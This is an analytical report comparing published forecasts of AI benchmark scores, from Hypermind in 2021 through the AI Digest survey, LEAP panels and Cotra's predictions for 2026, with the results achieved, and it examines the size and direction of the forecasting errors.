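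OSWorld measures whether a model can operate an ordinary computer. One task is to update a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts, and another is to add page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, so the best model, with a corrected result of 72.6%, did about as well as they did. But the test changed during the year, because a large update in July altered most of the tasks and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. The respondents forecast a score on the older version, and nobody knows what the best model of December 2025 would have scored on it.

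Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians typically need hours or days to solve one. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check, and the problems are designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level.

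The result of 40.7% is a poor measure of what models could do in mathematics, because many of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that a review using AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of them in May 2026. The next month Epoch AI corrected 123 of the problems in the survey question and removed five more, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news digest Backlist. If a third of the original problems were impossible to get right, 40.7% overall would mean about 61% on the sound ones. The respondents were forecasting the score on the original test, so their median forecast of 40% is still accurate.

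Five results are too few to say much about bias in the forecasts, especially since models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. Testing was also incomplete. Testing more models could have raised the best known scores but not lowered them, so the official results may be lower than what the best models of 2025 could have achieved, which would make the forecasts look more optimistic than they were.

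### How o3 split the sample

On 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the record had been 2%, and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues put the FrontierMath score at 24%, after adjusting for uncertainty about how much the model cost to run. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 submitted their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it.

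The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was for December 2025, but o3 exceeded it a year early. Epoch AI describes this median as around 30% below the final result, and the median after the announcement as around 10% too high. These are presumably percentage points, because a forecast 30% smaller than the final 40.7% would be about 28%, and o3 would not have exceeded that. If so, the median was about 11% before the announcement and about 51% after it.

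| FrontierMath forecasts | Approximate median | Result minus median, in points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 11% | +30 | +1.7 |
| After o3 | 51% | −10 | −0.4 |
| All respondents | 40% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The overall median was accurate because one group's forecasts were much too low and a larger group's were somewhat too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, FrontierMath would have been its worst result. If it had opened the survey two days later, the median would have been about ten points too high.

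The early forecasts were much like Hypermind's 2021 forecast for MATH. Both groups were predicting scores on a new and very hard mathematics test that models had barely started to solve. The Hypermind crowd anticipated 13% of the gain on MATH. AI Digest's early respondents expected a rise from 2% to about 11%, about 23% of the actual gain. So people who expected human-level AI within a few years could still badly underestimate progress on a benchmark when its score was near zero.

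The later respondents may have raised their forecasts too far because OpenAI's figure for o3 was higher than anyone else's. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model did worse in Epoch AI's April 2025 test than OpenAI had originally stated. Epoch AI's first figure was about 10%, and its highest is 18.7%. OpenAI may have used more computing power, and perhaps a different set of problems (180 rather than the 290 in Epoch AI's test), as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back.

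The survey used Epoch AI's scores to settle the question, but the later respondents started from o3's reported 24%, which another organisation had measured. Their median implied a gain of about 27 points over that figure. On Epoch AI's measurements, the gain was 22 points, from 18.7% to 40.7%. The starting figure may therefore account for about half of their ten-point error.

Epoch AI's analysis had been even more optimistic. In May 2025 it predicted a score clearly above 50% and considered even 75% reasonable, since models might soon solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems. The writer later blamed reading too much into o3's jump and assuming that the difficulty levels show which problems a model can solve, when models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. The faulty problems, discovered later, are another likely reason the forecast was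 too high. If a third of the test was impossible to get right, no model could have scored much above 67%.

People who forecast after o3 was announced had an advantage on the survey as a whole. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project came 41st overall but 8th among those who forecast before the announcement. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the 138 early forecasters and 33 of the 275 later ones, who were about twice as likely to finish that high. The leaderboard also covers questions about AI risks, company revenue and public opinion, so not all of this advantage comes from the benchmarks.

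### Why the forecasts missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found two common reasons for low forecasts. Some respondents said the tasks were very hard, without considering how quickly scores on such tests had been rising. Others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish a high score because it would suggest their models could carry out cyberattacks and would attract scrutiny, though Anthropic did publish a high score.

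The organisers also gave respondents an outdated record of 35%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, but Binksmith and colleagues only learned of this later. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. This assumes that respondents forecast by adding a gain to the listed record, and some certainly didn't. Still, the outdated record may explain as much of the error as poor judgement does.

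Respondents gave good reasons for expecting a high score on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning models seemed well suited to programming tasks, because a program can check the answers. Companies were working hard to improve their scores on this test, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. Benchmark scores have also often risen quickly through the middle of the range before slowing near the top. Many people therefore forecast close to 90%, about where they expected the score to level off.

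The best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI agrees with the respondents' arguments and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. It doubts that faulty problems held scores down to 80%, since estimates of the error rate are between 5% and 10%. But all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the median forecast of 88% required a single model to do better than all of them combined. The respondents could not have known this figure, but it shows how little room they had left for a few problems that models keep failing to solve.

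Some respondents worked from the old record of 55%, because the organisers took several weeks to update the figures in the survey. This would have lowered the median forecast, which might otherwise have been even further above the result. Any respondents who started from o3's 71.7% were using a score that Binksmith and colleagues did not accept as a record, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one.

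AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The two forecasts are not independent, because Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on both the scenario and the survey, and the respondents probably had similar views.

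Respondents who gave low forecasts for OSWorld mostly argued that language models were bad at interpreting images of a screen. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this obstacle, because a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. Later forecasts were more accurate. By June 2025 the median was 72.3% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), almost exactly the eventual result. But only 11 people had forecast there, and they had seen five or six more months of progress than the survey's respondents.

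### Confidence and timelines

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About four in ten of those who answered a benchmark question gave a valid range.

| Benchmark | Valid 80% ranges | Share that contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
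| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |

On average, the ranges contained the result about 81% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. By contrast, the 90% intervals from the 2021 Hypermind crowd missed two of four results. But the survey covered only five results, and the people who gave ranges may be more careful than those who did not. The OSWorld figure may also predate the correction of that benchmark's result from 66.3% to 72.6%.

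People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group's average score was −0.014 and the second's was 0.059, where higher is better. Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is very small. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

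AI Futures Project suggests that because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, the world would "naively" seem to be on track for human-level AI in 2030. The results give little support for this, because people who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate. The survey also can't show whether high scores translate into useful work, and someone who doubts that they do can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for much longer timelines.

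### Cotra's scorecard

Cotra came third on the leaderboard. Her result is more impressive because she submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In her own review, she noted that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the score from about 2% to about 24%. She called herself somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The survey's median forecast for revenue was also too low, at only about half the actual figure.

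Cotra had expected the opposite, because she felt that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated how useful AI would be. She couldn't check this because she had not written down clear predictions. Her 2025 record is a counterexample to the idea that benchmark forecasts are always too low, though it is one person's answers to five questions. Early in 2026, however, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her new forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

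### The prediction for Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge in January 2025, and said models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. One of its senior authors was Hendrycks, who had led the work on MATH and MMLU. His 2021 paper on MATH had suggested that even 40% on that benchmark was far out of reach without new methods, so his expectations had changed a good deal.

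Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions. One question is how many pairs of tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Most questions need a short exact answer, and about a quarter are multiple-choice. The organisers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if they got it right. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then selected from those.

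This procedure guaranteed low scores at the start. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, while o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero mean little, because models sometimes answer a question correctly by luck after failing it during selection.

Whether their prediction came true depends on which tools the model may use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published on 11 December, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 36.6% without tools and 50.0% when it could search the web and run code. The first score is well below the predicted threshold, and the second equals it. The original scores were for models without tools, so 36.6% is the fairer comparison. A model with web access could also, in principle, find some of the answers, since the questions and solutions are public.

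Other sources agree that models had not passed 50% without tools by the deadline. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives 38.3% as the best score on 2 February 2026 in the table kept by the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record on 12 February, with 48.4%. In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the test's contributors published the journal version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which does not include the prediction.

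Phan and colleagues had called a score above 50% plausible, which is weaker than calling it likely, so the outcome doesn't count heavily against them. The small crowd on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025), which covers the same test and deadline, made a firmer forecast and was further off. With 14 forecasters, the median was 64.6%, and the crowd gave a score above 50% roughly a three in four chance. With 24 forecasters, the estimate was 55.4%, still higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's score with tools. The score they expected came in 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 reached 61.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*.

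## Expert panel and individual forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Most forecasts for 2026 stay open until the end of the year, but by early December some results had passed the median forecasts. The largest set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. LEAP's median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey of 2025, gave up one of her 2026 forecasts after seven weeks because it already looked much too low. Traders on Manifold did better, and their forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was about two points below the best score so far.

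| Question | Forecaster | Median | Result so far | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% | Open, median already passed |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts | 33% | At least 33% | Open, median already reached |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) | Open |
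| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes (May) | Open |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | LEAP experts | 2030 | Likely parity (July 2026) | Open |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | LEAP superforecasters | 2028 | Likely parity (July 2026) | Open |
| 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January | 24 hours | About 12 hours (March), later models hard to measure | Open, Cotra now expects over 100 hours |
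| Highest ECI score in 2026 | Cotra, January | 169 | 174 | Open, median already passed |
| Highest ECI score in 2026 | Manifold, March | About 172 | 174 | Open, median already passed |

### How the panel works

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on its second survey, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people who worked in industry. Because fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, the median expert's forecast may differ a good deal from the median machine learning researcher's.

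The Forecasting Research Institute plans to run the panel for three years, according to its *Introducing LEAP*. Repeating questions shows whether panelists change their minds. In the summer of 2025, they predicted how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. They answered again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

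No benchmark can settle a question like that. On some other questions, panelists predict what the panel itself will later conclude, and their answers are easy to misdescribe. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of one early result after readers pointed out such an error. The forecasts below are easier to check because each refers to a published score.

### A hard programming benchmark

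LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from international programming contests. Its developers keep adding new problems to reduce the chance that a model has seen the answers in training. When it came out in 2025, the best model solved none of the hard problems on its first attempt without outside tools.

LEAP's fourth survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI had announced the model on 11 December, so respondents in the last nine days could have known about it, though probably not about this score.

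The problems change over time, and models may do worse on later sets, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if they do. The median forecast for 2026 is therefore at least 19 points too low. The forecast for 2030 can be exactly right only if no model beats GPT-5.2's score in the next four years.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the comparison depends on very few problems. The hard set had only 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the institute asked the question, the record was one solved problem, shared by four models. Together those models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model by only two. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the individual scores imply.

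GPT-5.2's five correct answers out of 15 are poor evidence that it was five times as good as earlier models at these problems, because the sample is small. The score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. A model that solved 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right out of 15 about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher.

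But the objection doesn't justify the forecast, because the panelists were predicting the best score of any single model, luck included. On a set of 15 problems, 14% is about two correct answers. So the median expert expected the record to rise by roughly one problem in 2026, and it soon rose by four.

The panelists disagreed a lot. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, so some of them could still be too optimistic.

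### The 80% time horizon

METR, which created RE-Bench, also measures models' time horizons. It runs each model six times on more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. The 50% time horizon is defined the same way and is longer.

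METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

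LEAP's eighth survey, which opened on 20 April 2026, listed the longest 80% time horizon as 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

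The median forecasts of experts and superforecasters match the long-run trend in time horizons, which implies that progress will slow from its recent rate. METR's first paper on the measure found that 50% time horizons had doubled every 212 days since 2019, but every 118 days since 2024. METR says that 50% and 80% time horizons follow very similar trends. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the slower rate gives 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and the faster one gives 6.7 hours.

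Panelists also predicted when a model would have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person eight hours. At the slower rate, this would happen around September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' median forecasts fit the usual pace until the end of 2026 and then a sharp slowdown, but they come from separate questions, and any individual expert may not have expected both.

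### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra published her predictions for the year on Planned Obsolescence. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon that METR had reported, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Her median prediction for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a true horizon of around 40 hours, which she thought would be too long for METR to measure accurately.

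By 5 March Cotra thought these forecasts were much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and then lowered it to about 12 hours after correcting an error in its analysis. Of the 19 software tasks in the tests that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts, and four every time. Cotra found it hard to believe that after ten more months of such progress, models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

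Cotra, who had by then joined METR, explained her original forecast of 24 hours. She remembered that time horizons doubled about twice a year, which turns 5 hours into 20, and raised the result to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. Other doubling times would have given very different forecasts.

| Assumed doubling time | Where it comes from | Time horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 5 hours |
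|---|---|---|
| 212 days | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | About 16 hours |
| 6 months | Cotra's rule of thumb | 20 hours |
| 118 days | Trend since 2024 | About 43 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 alone | About 54 hours |

Cotra thought she should have extrapolated from the past year alone. She had also left out more than a month of growth by starting her calculation in January, when Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November. But even the fastest trend in the table gives only about half of her new guess, so correcting the calculation does not fully explain her revision in March.

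Other forecasters also underestimated progress in early 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both estimated the current doubling time at about 5.5 months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, partly because METR had revised its tests and partly because new models had kept to the faster trend.

Traders on Manifold also revised their forecasts. In December 2025, prices on *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) implied a median of about 9 hours for the best 50% time horizon of any model released by the end of August. By February, the median had risen to nearly 13 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 exceeded the December median about six months before the deadline.

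A related forecast became outdated even faster. Researchers had measured how long a task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. Their median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, they tested GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks.

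### When the tasks become too easy

It may never become clear how far off Cotra's 24-hour forecast was. METR's estimates were already imprecise in January. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests include few very long tasks, and METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. The other times were estimates.

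When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it ran Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

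Cotra's question asked for the longest time horizon that METR reports, so her original forecast could officially count as too high if METR publishes no figure above 24 hours by the end of the year, even if the best models can do much longer tasks. The same could happen to the LEAP forecasts of the 80% time horizon, although those horizons are shorter and so should remain measurable for longer.

An independent analysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could make each time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Opus 4.6's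 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as successful ones raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split up an hour spent fixing one bug, because each step depends on the last, but a team can often divide a month-long software project and finish it much sooner than one person could. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra expects this to be only partly true, because large projects are hard to divide well. Even so, a forecast of 100 hours may describe a much smaller advance over 24 hours than it seems to.

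### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's January forecasts also included ten tasks that don't depend on METR's tests. She gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of five easier tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In August she reviewed them with the help of two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
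|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a high-quality text game or visual novel | Not done |
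| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

AI exceeded Cotra's expectations most in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs. Cotra thought her prediction about a journal paper had failed "in spirit". Some people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

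Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be possible by December. By mid-August, two of the easier ones were clearly done, a third probably was, and one of the harder ones arguably was. These counts, however, are compatible with good calibration, though four and a half months remained. She also noted that clearly defined tasks, like those she chose, tend to be easier for AI.

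### When AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting

In LEAP's fifth survey, whose results were published on 23 February 2026, respondents forecast when AI would do better than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A few months earlier, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model.

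ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket and more often require judgement about one-off events. On the main leaderboard, developers may combine several models and let them search for information.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate overall as the superforecasters, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figures were between 14% and 16%. Cassi's system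 was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

A small sample can hide a real difference, so these tests don't prove that the systems are equally good. The institute said the results fit parity better than a win for AI. The LEAP question was when AI would beat superforecasters, so it remains open. If AI clearly beats them soon, the superforecasters' median forecast will be more than a year too late and the experts' more than three.

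Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores date from July 2024. At that time the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they usually discuss their forecasts and update them often. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

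This is a strong objection to saying that AI matches superforecasters at their best. It is a weaker defence of the LEAP forecasts, because panelists were predicting when AI would beat that same 2024 baseline, and several of them had pointed out that the design favoured AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who thought that closing the last of the gap would be "brutally hard". Others expected AI to win early but thought the win would mean little. The superforecasters had the most detailed doubts about the test, but their median forecast was the earliest of the three groups' and is therefore the best so far.

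Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions suit a machine that can look up data. Even some market questions are like this, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. One respondent argued that with so many AI systems taking part, one was bound to pass the superforecasters by luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard in July. But the top three came from a single developer, so the 17 results are not independent.

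A more specific worry is that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to Good Judgment. The scoring method makes it possible to work out how far copying could take a system. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, explains that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster's adjusted score, s, is their average squared error minus the market's. Their published score is then

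100 × (1 − √(s + 0.0769)).

The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 means they were slightly more accurate than the market, and it gives a published score of 75.6. A system that copied the market price exactly would have an adjusted score of zero and a published score of 72.3.

Copying the market price can therefore bring a system close to the superforecasters on market questions, but not past them. Cassi's system ranked above them, so it must have improved on the price, although it may have done so by consulting other markets. The superforecasters' score is also uncertain because it covers only 57 resolved market questions. These count as much toward the overall result as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

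Good Judgment cited other comparisons in which people were still ahead. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It also noted that professional forecasters had led AI in all of Metaculus's quarterly contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, put the professionals ahead too. That lead has nearly disappeared. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August.

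### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In January 2026, Epoch AI's index combined 37 benchmarks into one scale. Its scores are not percentages, so they are not capped at 100. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score that month, 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what that trend gives.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The top score had therefore risen by 20 points since January, while Cotra had expected 15. At the rate she assumed, the extra five points would have taken about four months. Her ECI forecast seems to have been much more accurate than her forecast of METR's time horizon, although both started from a trend. The ECI's recent growth rate was fairly clear,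 but for the time horizon she had to choose between very different doubling times.

The Manifold market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses a question from AI Digest's survey for 2026. These were its prices in March.

| Highest ECI score in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 155 | 1.8% |
| 155 to 160 | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% |
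| 175 to 180 | 19% |
| 180 to 185 | 7% |
| 185 or more | 7% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median is about 172 and a score of 174 falls at the 61st percentile. The result so far is in the range traders thought most likely. They had two more months of information than Cotra, including the release of Opus 4.6, so their smaller error doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

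The market will use the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December. Another strong model could still raise it, and Epoch AI could recalculate the scale. The rules exclude systems that cost more to run than paying people to do the same work. Lifland makes the final decision.

Cotra estimated that an ECI score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, though she expected the actual score to be nearer 80%. In LEAP's early surveys, 23% of experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. If Cotra's conversion is roughly right, the best models of November 2026 were close to saturating it. The conversion is only a rough guide because she made it before Epoch AI corrected many of the problems.

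A record on the index also doesn't mean a model can do a person's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

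## The size and direction of the misses compared

Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high, and the largest errors were underestimates. There is no clear sign that the errors have shrunk. In the table below, each error is the result minus the forecast, so a plus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Test and date | Forecaster | Median forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
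|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | At least +19 | At least +1.1 |
| Cybench, December 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 | +0.9 |
| OSWorld, December 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.6 |
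| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.4 |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 | +0.2 |
| Something Something v2, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| FrontierMath, December 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| QuALITY (hard half), January 2025 | Metaculus | 85% | 77% | −8 | −0.5 |
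| SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | −10.5 | −0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, December 2025 | Metaculus | 55.4% | 36.6% | −18.8 | −0.8 |

On Cybench, for example, the forecast was 62%, or odds of 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, and the result was 82%, or odds of 0.82/0.18 = 4.56. The error is ln(4.56/1.63) = 1.03, which means the best model's odds of solving a task were 2.8 times what the median respondent expected. On MATH in 2022, the odds were seven times what the crowd expected.

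The Humanity's Last Exam row uses the result for a model without tools. With tools, the best score was 50.0%, which reduces the error to −5.4 points, or −0.2 in log-odds. The LiveCodeBench Pro question is still open, but its error can only stay the same or grow.

### Have the errors shrunk?

The 2021 crowd's four forecasts for June 2022 missed by an average of 0.67 in log-odds, ignoring direction. The AI Digest survey's four forecasts in the table missed by an average of 0.54. The survey's slightly smaller error depends on two mathematics tests, MATH and FrontierMath. Without MATH, the 2021 crowd's average error was 0.25. The survey's FrontierMath median mixes forecasts from before and after o3. With only the earlier forecasts, the survey's average error would have been about 0.96, and with only the later ones, 0.64.

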